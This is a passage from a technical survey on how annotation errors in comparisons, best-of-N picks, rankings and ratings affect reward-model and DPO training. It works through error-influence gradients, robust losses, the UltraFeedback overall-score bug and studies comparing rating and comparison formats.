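Two robust versions of DPO did not help against the most severe errors. Both put more weight on high-loss comparisons, and wrong comparisons tend to have a high loss. With top-rank errors in every list, they scored −0.056 and −0.016 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.039 for ordinary DPO.

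### Two responses or four during online training

Wu and colleagues also tested the loss in online training, where the language model generates new responses as it learns and a fixed reward model ranks them. They added no errors, so the only mistakes were the reward model's own. The table shows how often that reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's, and how often GPT-4 preferred it to the dataset's chosen response:

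| Model and measure | 2 responses | 4 responses | 2 responses, robust | 4 responses, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, reward model | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GPT-4 | 7.8% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward model | 67.2% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 | 25.0% | 23.8% | 27.7% | 28.9% |

Without the robust term, ranking four responses worked no better than comparing two, and slightly worse as judged by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists carry more information but also require finer distinctions, which the reward model often gets wrong. With the robust term, ranking four responses worked better than comparing two, and they interpret this to mean that the term makes longer lists reliable.

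However, most of the improvement in GPT-4's verdicts also appeared with two responses. With the robust loss, going from two responses to four added only 0.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. The results also depend on $\rho$, which is 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger in the table. At 0.02, Qwen3-8B with four responses won only 24.2% of GPT-4's comparisons, slightly less than the 25.0% it won with two responses and no correction.

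## Best-of-N choices: what a wrong pick changes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained a language model on human judgments. The project used best-of-N choices, which record only the winner. Labelers picked the best of four texts, because showing more options spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more responses.

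### The loss for a single pick

The standard model for such picks is the multinomial logit, which is the first stage of Plackett-Luce on its own. If the annotator picks response $b$ and the current scores are $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s_b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j}} = -s_b + \log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with this loss. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives the DPO version, which uses $\hat r$ as the score.

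The gradient is that of the first Plackett-Luce stage, with positive numbers again meaning a push downward. In the running example:

| Recorded pick | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| D (wrong) | +0.64 | +0.24 | +0.09 | −0.97 |
| Error influence | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The annotator's choice affects only the term $-s_b$. Recording D instead of A therefore moves exactly one unit of gradient from A to D, regardless of the scores or the length of the list. B and C lose either way, so their gradients don't change. One flipped comparison between A and D has the same error influence.

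### Splitting the pick into pairs

Developers whose software accepts only pairs can replace a pick with $N-1$ comparisons, one between the winner and each rival. A wrong pick of D then becomes three wrong comparisons, which rank D above A, B and C. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the summed influence is −2.61 on D, +1.39 on A and +0.61 on each of B and C. Averaging over the three pairs reduces the influence on D to −0.87, but the error still affects B and C.

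When all scores are equal, as at the start of DPO training, the summed influence is a shift of 2 units from A to D, with no effect on B or C. The difference between the two losses grows as the model learns to separate the responses.

If many annotators judge the same four responses and each response has its own free score, splitting each choice into three pairs does not change the final fit. The loss on the pairs and the loss on the whole choice are both lowest when every score equals the logarithm of the number of times annotators picked that response, plus a constant. Splitting does change how strongly a wrong pick affects a single training step. The final fit is not guaranteed to be the same for a network that sees each prompt once, and splitting gives that network three wrong examples to memorize instead of one.

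### What the missing stages would have added

When an annotator ranks the responses D, A, B, C, the second stage of the ranking partly protects A. A best-of-4 choice of D has no second stage, so the record would be the same if the annotator had thought A the worst of the four.

Recording only the top choice also keeps some mistakes out of the data. If an annotator correctly picks A but would have ranked C and D in the wrong order, that mistake never enters the data.

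For the mistakes that do get in, the damage to the fitted scores can be large. Suppose $n$ annotators judge the four responses and one of them makes a mistake. To first order, the margins change as follows:

| Mistake at the top | Margin | Best-of-4 choice | Whole ranking, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first instead of A | A over B | −5.8/n | −3.1/n |
| D first instead of A | A over D | −32.7/n | −7.2/n |

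(In the ranking column, the other responses keep their correct order.) The second row is so lopsided because annotators rarely pick D. Out of 100 picks, D should get about three. One mistaken pick makes it four, which raises D's fitted score by roughly 0.3, while A drops from 64 picks to 63 and its score barely changes.

Random carelessness has a milder effect on the top of the list. Suppose annotators pick at random one time in ten and otherwise follow the model. With plenty of data, the measured margins are:

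| Margin | True value | Best-of-4 choices | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| A over D | 3 | 2.42 | 2.28 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

A random pick from four responses selects any given one only a quarter of the time, so A's lead shrinks slightly less than it does in pairwise data. But random picks make up a large share of the few that C and D receive, and the margin between those two shrinks by a third. Best-of-N choices therefore seem better suited to finding good responses than to ranking bad ones.

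### How often annotators pick the wrong response

The chance of a wrong pick depends less on N than on how many responses are close to the best one. An annotator who follows the multinomial logit picks A 73% of the time when B is the only alternative. Adding C lowers this to 67%, and then adding D lowers it to 64%. Even with infinitely many more responses, each one point worse than the last, it would only fall to 63%. But if the four scores were 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, the annotator would pick the best response only 29% of the time.

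Those frequent mistakes are small. In the tight list, the picked response scores 0.14 below the best on average, compared with 0.51 in the running example, where wrong picks are half as common.

A larger N brings the top responses closer together in quality. If true quality follows a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best response is 1.13 standard deviations for two responses, 0.73 for four and 0.48 for sixteen. As N grows, labelers pick the wrong response more often, but each wrong pick tends to be closer in quality to the best response.

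Confusing two nearly equal top responses does little harm, even though the error influence of a single wrong pick does not depend on the margin. As with pairwise flips, a recording fault that swaps A and B sometimes changes a pick of the weaker B to the better A, so its average influence is only 0.41 in the running example and zero for a tie. If the trained model learns to prefer B to an almost equal A, users still get a response that is almost as good.

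The procedure for finding the best response also affects how often the pick is wrong. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) suggest a knockout tournament. This takes $N-1$ comparisons, not the maximum of $\log_2 N$, rounded up, that they state, which is the number of rounds. The best of 16 responses must win four matches, so if each match has a 10% chance of going the wrong way, it wins the tournament only 66% of the time.

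Ziegler and colleagues measured how often people agree on the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of sentiment tasks and 46% of summaries of online posts. If each task has one right answer and mistakes fall evenly on the other three responses, the researchers picked wrongly about 24% of the time, and the labelers about 56% of the time on sentiment and 44% on summaries. These figures probably overstate the error rates because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, similar texts often have no clear right answer.

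Training still worked on the sentiment task, where labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 picks to the original 88% of the time. Increasing the number of picks to 20,000 hardly improved the model. However, the same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the results, so they would have counted any mistake they shared as success. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

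### Keeping the highest- and lowest-scored responses

Many developers now use a reward model instead of people to pick responses. They generate N responses per prompt, score them and train DPO on the highest-scoring response against the lowest-scoring one. *BEACON* (2025) describes a typical version that generates 16 responses per prompt and drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical.

Selecting the extremes also selects scoring errors. Suppose the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. Suppose separately that 2% of responses have some feature that fools the reward model into scoring them above everything else, such as a confident tone. The table treats the two kinds of error one at a time:

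| N | Top score, above average | Its true quality, above average | Top and bottom in the wrong order | Top response fools the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 8% | 10% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1% | 28% |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | under 0.1% | 98% |

Ordinary errors inflate the top score, and half of that score is luck at every N. But these errors rarely reverse the order of the top and bottom responses, because the true gap between them also grows with N. Selecting extremes is a good way to avoid near-tie errors, but it doesn't protect against rare, large ones. Those affect 2% of responses at every N, yet with 200 responses per prompt, almost every prompt has at least one, and selecting extremes picks it out.

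Statisticians call this overestimation of the best-looking option the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average, but the option it rates highest achieves nothing. The model's errors are concentrated where data are sparse, and the search for a maximum selects an option from that region.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied N from 5 to 200 responses per prompt. They trained four language models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored responses, then evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Performance did not improve steadily as N grew, and some models got worse, most clearly Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

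They then changed only the rejected response, taking the lowest-scored of five random responses instead of the lowest of all N. With this change, results mostly improved as N rose to 200. With 400 responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate (adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers) of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual highest-against-lowest pairs.

This suggests that wrongly high scores aren't the main cause, since choosing the top response from a larger set should then have hurt in both experiments. The problem seems to come from the lowest-scored responses. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the most extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The lowest-scored response may also be so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it, or it may be a decent response with a wrongly low score. The experiment doesn't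 distinguish between these explanations. The AI judge may also share some of the reward model's preferences, which would hide errors in the highest scores.

Pukdee and colleagues study the effect of N on reward models in theory. When the rejected response is a separate random draw and there are many possible responses, the learned margin between $y$ and $y'$ is approximately

$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')},$$

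where $F(y)$ is the share of responses that are no better than $y$. A response at the 90th percentile leads the median response by 0.59 when $N=2$ and by 8.8 when $N=16$, although neither response has changed. Larger margins make the order easier to learn from few examples. The price is that comparisons between two middling responses become rare, because the winner nearly always comes from the top.

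Their experiments fit this account fairly well. On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. On synthetic data, $N=2$ overtook $N=8$ once there were enough pairs and led by up to 10 percentage points.

All of this assumes that the labeler always picks the best response. Random flips would remove much of the benefit, because even a 1% flip rate limits a directly measured margin to 4.6. The advice to use a large N when labels are scarce is therefore safest when the labels are also reliable.

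### One, two or more picks from five

An annotator can also name the best few responses in order, which is a compromise between a single pick and a full ranking. Tang and Feng compared these options on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They generated five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model and kept only the top one, two, three or four positions. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

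| Positions kept | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Top 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Top 3 | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Top 4 | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Tang and Feng suggest that two positions work best because lower positions are harder to order, so longer lists add noise. That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. The standard errors on the plain AlpacaEval win rates are about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the biggest gap, and three positions do better on Arena-Hard. The length-controlled differences are larger than their standard errors, but those errors don't include variation between training runs.

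Results with the multinomial logit loss are no clearer. DPO on the best and worst of the five answers won 40.2% on AlpacaEval, while the multinomial logit won 48.1% with a best-of-5 choice and 47.7% with the top two positions. After length control the three were nearly level, at 41.2%, 41.3% and 40.1%, so much of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two positions did worst, at 33.0% after length control, and took 11.5 hours to train, against 3.5 hours for the multinomial logit.

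The numbers in the table come from a different model of choice, a version of the Mallows model that uses only the order of the responses and ignores the distances between them. If $d$ of the $N$ responses are better than $y$, the annotator picks $y$ with probability

$$P(y) = \frac{\phi^{\,d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{N-1}},$$

where $\phi$, between 0 and 1, measures how erratic the picks are. With $\phi = 0.37$, this gives the same probabilities as the multinomial logit in the running example, including 3.2% for D. The models differ when the scores change. If A's score rose from 3 to 10, the multinomial logit would put D's chance at about 0.005%, and the Mallows model would leave it at 3.2%. With two responses, the Mallows model amounts to a constant flip rate.

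Tang and Feng argue that this makes the model robust to noisy feedback, which may help explain its good results. Their training loss gives the idea some support, since it sums terms of the form $\sigma(s_i - s_b)$, one for each rival $i$ of the picked response $b$, and no term can exceed 1. In the running example, a wrong pick of D pushes D up exactly as hard as a correct pick of A pushes A up. Under the multinomial logit, the wrong push is 2.7 times as strong as the correct one.

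But robustness remains a hypothesis, because the experiment injected no errors and had no condition with cleaner labels. The only errors were the reward model's own, and their rate is unknown. The advantage also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, the Mallows loss scored 27.4% with pairs, 25.4% with a single pick and 25.8% with the top two, while ordinary DPO scored 25.9%.

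### How much a single winner reveals

A pick from ten responses looks as if it should carry more information than a pick from two. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove that for learning a complete ranking, it hardly does. In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses $k$ out of $n$ items and sees only the winner, drawn from a Plackett-Luce model. Finding a nearly correct ranking with probability $1-\delta$ takes on the order of

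$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

rounds, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. The group size $k$ does not appear in the formula, so in the worst case large groups are no faster than pairs. Roughly speaking, every item needs a certain number of wins before its score is reliable, and each round produces one win however many items take part. If the learner sees the top $m$ items in order, it needs about $m$ times fewer rounds.

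Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about winner-only feedback. They consider a fixed set of items and a broad class of choice models that includes Plackett-Luce. With full rankings, the number of annotations needed grows as $V/\varepsilon^2$, where $V$ is an upper bound on the variance of the annotator's noise and $\varepsilon$ (here a tolerance, not a flip rate) is the largest difference in true scores that the learner may get the wrong way round. With only winners, it grows as

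$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the chance that the least-picked item wins. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

The two results differ because their error measures penalize different mistakes. Saha and Gopalan measure errors in the Plackett-Luce weights, $e^{s}$, which are close to zero for all poor items, so confusing two poor items adds little to the error. Alovisetti and colleagues measure errors in the scores $s$ themselves and weight every part of the ranking equally.

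In the running example, $P_{\min}$ is 3.2%. Best-of-4 choices need about nine times as many lists as full rankings to measure the margin between C and D with the same precision, and about five times as many for the margin between A and D.

Under Alovisetti and colleagues' formulas, doubling the variance of the noise doubles the number of annotations needed in either format. A developer who only wants to recognize the best responses can mostly ignore the penalty for rare winners. The penalty matters more for a safety reward model that has to distinguish a mildly bad answer from a dangerous one, because annotators would seldom pick either. However, these theorems assume repeated judgments of the same items, while a reward model has to generalize from prompts that annotators usually see once.

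### Letting annotators reject every response

If all N responses are bad, an ordinary best-of-N choice still forces the annotator to name a winner, and training pushes that response up. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an option to reject them all. It enters the multinomial logit as an extra candidate whose score is fixed at zero:

$$P(\text{pick } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

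Ordinary choices determine only the margins between scores, but the fixed zero makes each score meaningful on its own. A response is acceptable for its prompt if its $R$ is positive and unacceptable if its $R$ is negative. In an experiment on movie-review sentiment, Rho and Lee used this threshold to decide whether to return a response, and returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-N sampling did.

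With the new option, annotators can also mistakenly reject a list when A was the right pick. This error pushes A down by one unit, and no other response gains. Repeated errors lower the whole scale. Suppose the threshold in the running example lies halfway between B and C, so that the four values of $R$ are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If annotators carelessly reject one in ten of the lists they would otherwise have picked from, every fitted score drops by about 0.63. The responses stay in the correct order, but B falls to −0.13 and now counts as unacceptable.

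Rho and Lee warn that developers can cause a similar shift by rebalancing a dataset in which rejections are unusually common or rare. A simpler alternative is to discard rejected lists, as HelpSteer2-Preference did with pairs that annotators marked "Neither response is valid". This avoids forced winners but removes the only evidence of where the threshold lies.

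## Ratings: how a wrong score enters training

When annotators rate responses one at a time, the reward model learns to predict the annotator's number, so training is an ordinary regression. A wrong rating directly affects only one response. But the size of the mistake matters, which it can't in a comparison or a ranking because those record only the order.

### The gradient of a wrong rating

Suppose annotators use a scale from 1 to 10. Adding one to every score in the running example makes the scores fit this scale, so A, B, C and D deserve ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model already predicts these numbers. If the annotator gives response $y$ the rating $a$, the half-squared loss and its derivative are

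$$\ell = \tfrac12\big(r(x,y) - a\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r(x,y)} = r(x,y) - a.$$

Let $a^*$ be the correct rating. The error influence is then

$$\Delta = \big(r(x,y) - a\big) - \big(r(x,y) - a^*\big) = a^* - a.$$

The current score cancels, so the influence equals the size of the slip at every stage of training. If an annotator gives A a 3 instead of a 4, the influence on A is 1. If an annotator means to give D a 1 but types 10, the influence on D is −9, which pushes its score up. In both cases, the influence on the other three responses is zero.

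In a network, responses share parameters, so the false 10 for D also changes the scores of other responses. With a linear score, the change for any other response $u$ is proportional to $\phi(x,D)^\top\phi(x',u)$. A rating involves all of D's features, including its topic, whereas a comparison between A and D involves only the features in which they differ. The false 10 therefore raises the scores of A, B and C to the extent that they resemble D. If all four scores rise equally, their order doesn't change, but the model now overrates answers to prompts of that kind.

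### Units and large slips

The slip's influence of 9 is in rating points, so it depends on the scale. If a developer divides all ratings by 100 before training, the influence drops to 0.09. The 9 therefore does not mean that the slip does nine times as much harm as a flipped comparison.

The shift in the fitted scores is a fairer measure, as long as one rating point equals one unit of score, as in the running example. If $n$ annotators rate all four responses and each response has its own free score, the fitted scores are average ratings, so one false 10 for D reduces A's lead over D by $9/n$. With $n$ rankings, putting D first in one of them reduced this lead by $10.5/n$ after splitting into pairs and by $7.2/n$ under Plackett-Luce. The largest possible rating slip is about as harmful as the worst misplacement in a ranking. A rating of 5 would also put D above A, but would reduce A's lead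 by only $4/n$.

Careless ratings also shrink margins more evenly than careless choices do. If annotators give a random rating one time in ten, every margin shrinks by 10%, so A's lead is 2.70 over D and 0.90 over B. With the same carelessness, pairwise comparisons gave leads of 2.28 and 0.89. But random ratings add scatter. Even if every careful rating of D is exactly 1, the random ones give D's ratings a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

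Developers can limit the effect of large slips by changing the loss. The absolute error $|r(x,y) - a|$ has a gradient of $+1$ or $-1$, however far off the rating is. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold $\kappa$, so its gradient never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. If the model already predicts a 1 for D, the false 10 has an influence of size 9 under the half-squared loss but only 1 under the absolute error or a Huber loss with $\kappa = 1$. In general, the influence can reach 2 under the absolute error and $2\kappa$ under the Huber loss, because the wrong and correct gradients can point in opposite directions. If nine annotators give D a 1 and a tenth mistakenly types 10, the fitted score is 1.9 with squared error, 1.11 with the Huber loss at $\kappa = 1$, and 1 with absolute error.

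Losses that limit the effect of a wrong score, such as absolute error, also discount the sincere ratings of a minority. If three of ten annotators sincerely give response D a 10 and the other seven give it a 1, the prediction that minimizes absolute error is 1, while the one that minimizes squared error is 3.7. These losses also protect less when each response has only one rating, because there are no other ratings to outweigh a mistaken one. The network then has to rely on what it learned from similar responses.

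Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a loss that limits slips in another way. They rescaled ratings from a seven-point scale to numbers between 0 and 1, passed the network's output $f$ through the logistic function and trained on $(\sigma(f) - a)^2$. The error influence is

$$\Delta = 2\,(a^* - a)\,\sigma(f)\big(1-\sigma(f)\big).$$

A rating error that spans the entire scale has an influence of 0.5 if the model predicts the midpoint and 0.18 if it predicts 0.1. A wrong rating therefore affects a confident model less, whereas under Bradley-Terry a wrong label has the most effect when the model is confidently right. But correct ratings also have little effect on a model that is confidently wrong.

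### Turning ratings into pairs or winners

Developers who want to use DPO or a Bradley-Terry loss have to convert ratings into comparisons, which changes which slips matter:

| Slip | Error influence in regression | Comparisons implied by the ratings | Highest-rated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D gets 2 instead of 1 | 1 on D | C and D tie, no flips | A |
| D gets 5 instead of 1 | 4 on D | 3 flips | D |
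| D gets 10 instead of 1 | 9 on D | 3 flips | D |
| A gets 1 instead of 4 | 3 on A | 2 flips, A and D tie | B |

Converting ratings to comparisons removes a small error unless the wrong rating ties with or passes another response's rating. If the four ratings were 9, 7, 4 and 2, a one-point error would change none of the six comparisons. Once D has passed A, a larger error changes nothing more, so conversion limits the damage. Conversion also spreads that damage to the other responses, exactly as if the annotator had ranked D first.

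Using the highest-scored response as the chosen one makes overrating worse than underrating. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how developers built its standard two-response version. They took the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. If the worst response mistakenly gets a 10, it becomes the chosen response, and the pair is wrong whichever response is rejected. If the best response mistakenly gets a 1, the second-best becomes the chosen response, and the pair is wrong only if the best one is picked as the rejected response, which happens a third of the time.

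### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

A bug in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) produced the more damaging kind of error. GPT-4 assessed four responses to each of 63,967 prompts in two ways. It scored all four side by side from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each response separately and gave it one overall score.

Developers at Argilla, which makes data-labeling software, sorted the examples in the UltraFeedback dataset by overall score and found scathing critiques next to scores of 10. One of the developers, dvsrepo (2023), reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses rated 1 or less had been recorded with a 10 or another high score, such as 8 or 7.5. The post does not identify the cause. Code that mistook scores of 1 or less for fractions and multiplied them by ten would produce these numbers, but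 this is a guess.

A colleague ran a sentiment classifier on the critiques of the top-scored responses and found about 1,800 cases with a score of 10 and a negative critique. This may be an undercount, since the classifier labeled a critique positive with 99% confidence when it criticized the response for containing no output. On the model card for Notus, a chat model that Argilla trained, dvilasuero put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000.

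The false 10s were less than 1% of the 255,864 overall scores but affected about 3% of the prompts. Selecting the highest of four scores roughly quadrupled the error rate, because a response with a false 10 is nearly always chosen. Experiments with random flips suggest that a 3% flip rate does little harm. But these errors had a common cause, and many of the wrongly chosen responses were useless, so the errors' effects on the network are less likely to cancel out than those of random flips.

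The bug does not account for the much larger figure that Wu gives, that corrected ratings chose a different response in nearly half of all examples. According to dvilasuero, the chosen response changed in about 50% of cases when Argilla replaced the overall scores with the average of the four aspect ratings. The team had not yet finished repairing the overall scores. Most of the changes therefore reflect a disagreement between two sets of ratings, and only a few percent can be due to the roughly 2,000 known errors. (Two unrelated ways of picking one winner from four would disagree 75% of the time.)

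Some of that disagreement probably comes from ties, and some may reflect different priorities, so a changed winner is not necessarily a corrected error. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that GPT-4 often gave identical scores to the chosen and rejected responses, in which case an arbitrary rule picked the winner. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that reducing UltraFeedback's four ratings to one verdict forces a choice between values when helpfulness conflicts with safety.

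Argilla trained Notus on the new pairs, using the recipe for Zephyr-7B-beta, an earlier model trained on the old pairs. Notus scored higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval. This supports switching to the aspect ratings but doesn't show how much harm the bug did, because the switch changed many other winners too. dvilasuero left open which ratings would work better once the bug was fixed.

The number of remaining winners that are wrong is also hard to estimate. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that a separately trained reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's preferences, and describes this as close to the dataset's 59–68% agreement with humans. But Cui and colleagues counted ties when they measured agreement with humans, so random verdicts would match only 33% of the time, compared with 50% in a choice between two responses. Only a quarter of the pairs they checked came from UltraFeedback.

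### Strict and lenient annotators

A rating also depends on how generous the annotator is. A simple model is

$$a_{ij} = q_j + b_i + e_{ij},$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of response $j$, $b_i$ is annotator $i$'s constant offset (negative for a strict annotator) and $e_{ij}$ is random error. If the same person rates A and B, the difference between the ratings is $q_A - q_B$ plus random error, and the offset cancels. If different people rate them, the difference also contains $b_1 - b_2$. A strict annotator who takes off a point would give A a 3, and a lenient one who adds a point would give B a 4, which reverses their order although neither of them slipped.

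If offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point and there are no other errors, two ratings from different people put A and B in the wrong order 24% of the time and A and D 2% of the time, while two ratings from the same person always put them in the right order.

In regression, an annotator's offset adds the same error to every rating they give. These errors average out if many annotators rate randomly assigned responses. But if one strict annotator rates all the programming answers, the model learns that programming answers are worse than others. This hardly affects best-of-N sampling, which only compares answers to the same prompt. It matters more when a developer keeps only responses above a fixed score, a use for which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) recommends regression models.

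Subtracting each annotator's average rating removes a constant offset, but it introduces a new error if some annotators happened to get better responses than others. It also doesn't correct for differences in spread. Someone who uses only 4 to 6 can rank responses as accurately as someone who uses the entire scale, but will report smaller gaps.

AI and human annotators can also differ in how harshly they rate. In Bansal and colleagues' data, humans gave a large share of responses the top rating of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5% of the time. Pooling the two sets of ratings would favor the responses that humans happened to rate.

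Even a single annotator's offset cancels only if it stays constant. Cui and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's standards shifted when it scored responses separately. Reward models trained on a mix that included the aspect ratings predicted human preferences with 71.0% accuracy across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for the overall scores. Most of the gap came from one dataset, WebGPT (65.2% against 62.0%). Scoring the aspects side by side may have helped, but so may their finer criteria. If the overall scores still contained the bug at that point, it would also have widened the gap.

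### Ties and coarse scales

Rounding to a whole number can't reverse the order of two responses, but it can make them tie. If two responses deserve 3.4 and 2.6 and both get a 3, these are two small errors in regression, each with an influence of 0.4. A developer who converts the ratings to preference pairs has to discard the tied pair or break the tie. If the responses differ in quality, breaking the tie at random gives the wrong winner half the time.

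Ties are common because annotators use only part of the scale. Ratings spread evenly and independently over seven values would tie in about 14% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues found ties in 57.4% of pairs rated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave most responses a 5 or 6, and in 40.8% of pairs rated by humans. They used regression partly because conversion would have discarded more than half of the AI ratings.

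Some of these ties hide real preferences. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses on a five-point scale and then say which was better. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. These ties made up about 27% of all pairs, so the scale was too coarse to express a preference in roughly 12% of all pairs.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

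A rating can also conflict with a comparison of the same responses when neither contains a slip. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and converted the ratings to an order. The two disagreed in 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and in 59.4% of 500 pairs for humans. (The paper's introduction assigns these figures the other way round, but its detailed results show that the higher one belongs to the humans.)

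Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Preferences reversed in only 8.9% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 14.2% for humans, but these figures understate the problem because so many pairs were ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Overall agreement was also only slightly better than chance, at 42% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% for humans. Unrelated verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would agree on 38% and 33% of pairs, respectively.

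Several features of the experiment lowered agreement. Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons, so differences in taste and severity counted as differences between formats. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed, which turned position bias into ties. Disagreements were also somewhat more common on close pairs. When both formats named a winner, the human ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they didn't.

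The format also seems to change what people pay attention to. In one task, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the two responses preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the responses one at a time focused on broken rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. It's not clear which group was wrong.

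This difference carries over to the trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured how often the picks beat answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. With a small network, RoBERTa-Large, as the reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the win rates were:

| Training data | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
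|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings, with regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 45% | 46% |

Training on ratings or comparisons worked best when the evaluation used the same format. The pattern persisted when both reward models used the same pairwise loss, so the judgments themselves must be at least partly responsible. The results were more lopsided with human judges and a larger reward model. When the judges compared answers, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated answers, training on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points and training on ratings by 5.0, a difference well within sampling error for 553 prompts. An experiment that trains on corrupted ratings and tests with comparisons therefore needs a baseline trained on clean ratings. Otherwise, part of the gap between the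 formats will look like damage from the corruption.

### Matched data in HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. The same annotators saw both responses, rated them and then compared them, so any tendency to rate consistently high or low canceled out, and annotators could keep their answers consistent. Averaging the three most similar annotations of each pair also removed much of the noise. The contrast with Bansal and colleagues' results suggests that much of the disagreement between formats comes from how annotators do the work.

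Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry model that also used the strength of each preference scored 92.7. They conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators provided. The 0.3-point gap between regression and the better Bradley-Terry model is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point. They also chose learning rates and checkpoints by RewardBench score, which makes small differences even less reliable.

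Training first on ratings and then on comparisons with preference strengths worked best, raising the score to 93.7. When Wang and colleagues replaced the comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than after the first stage. The derived pairs also did worse in DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.4% for direct comparisons and 38.1% for the model before training. Pairs derived from ratings therefore seem to be a poor substitute for direct comparisons, even when the same person provides both.

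The regression models trained for two epochs, while the Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one. One possible reason is that a rating gives the network a finite target. A network that memorizes a mistaken rating of 10 stops at 10, but one that memorizes a flipped comparison can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin in the wrong direction.

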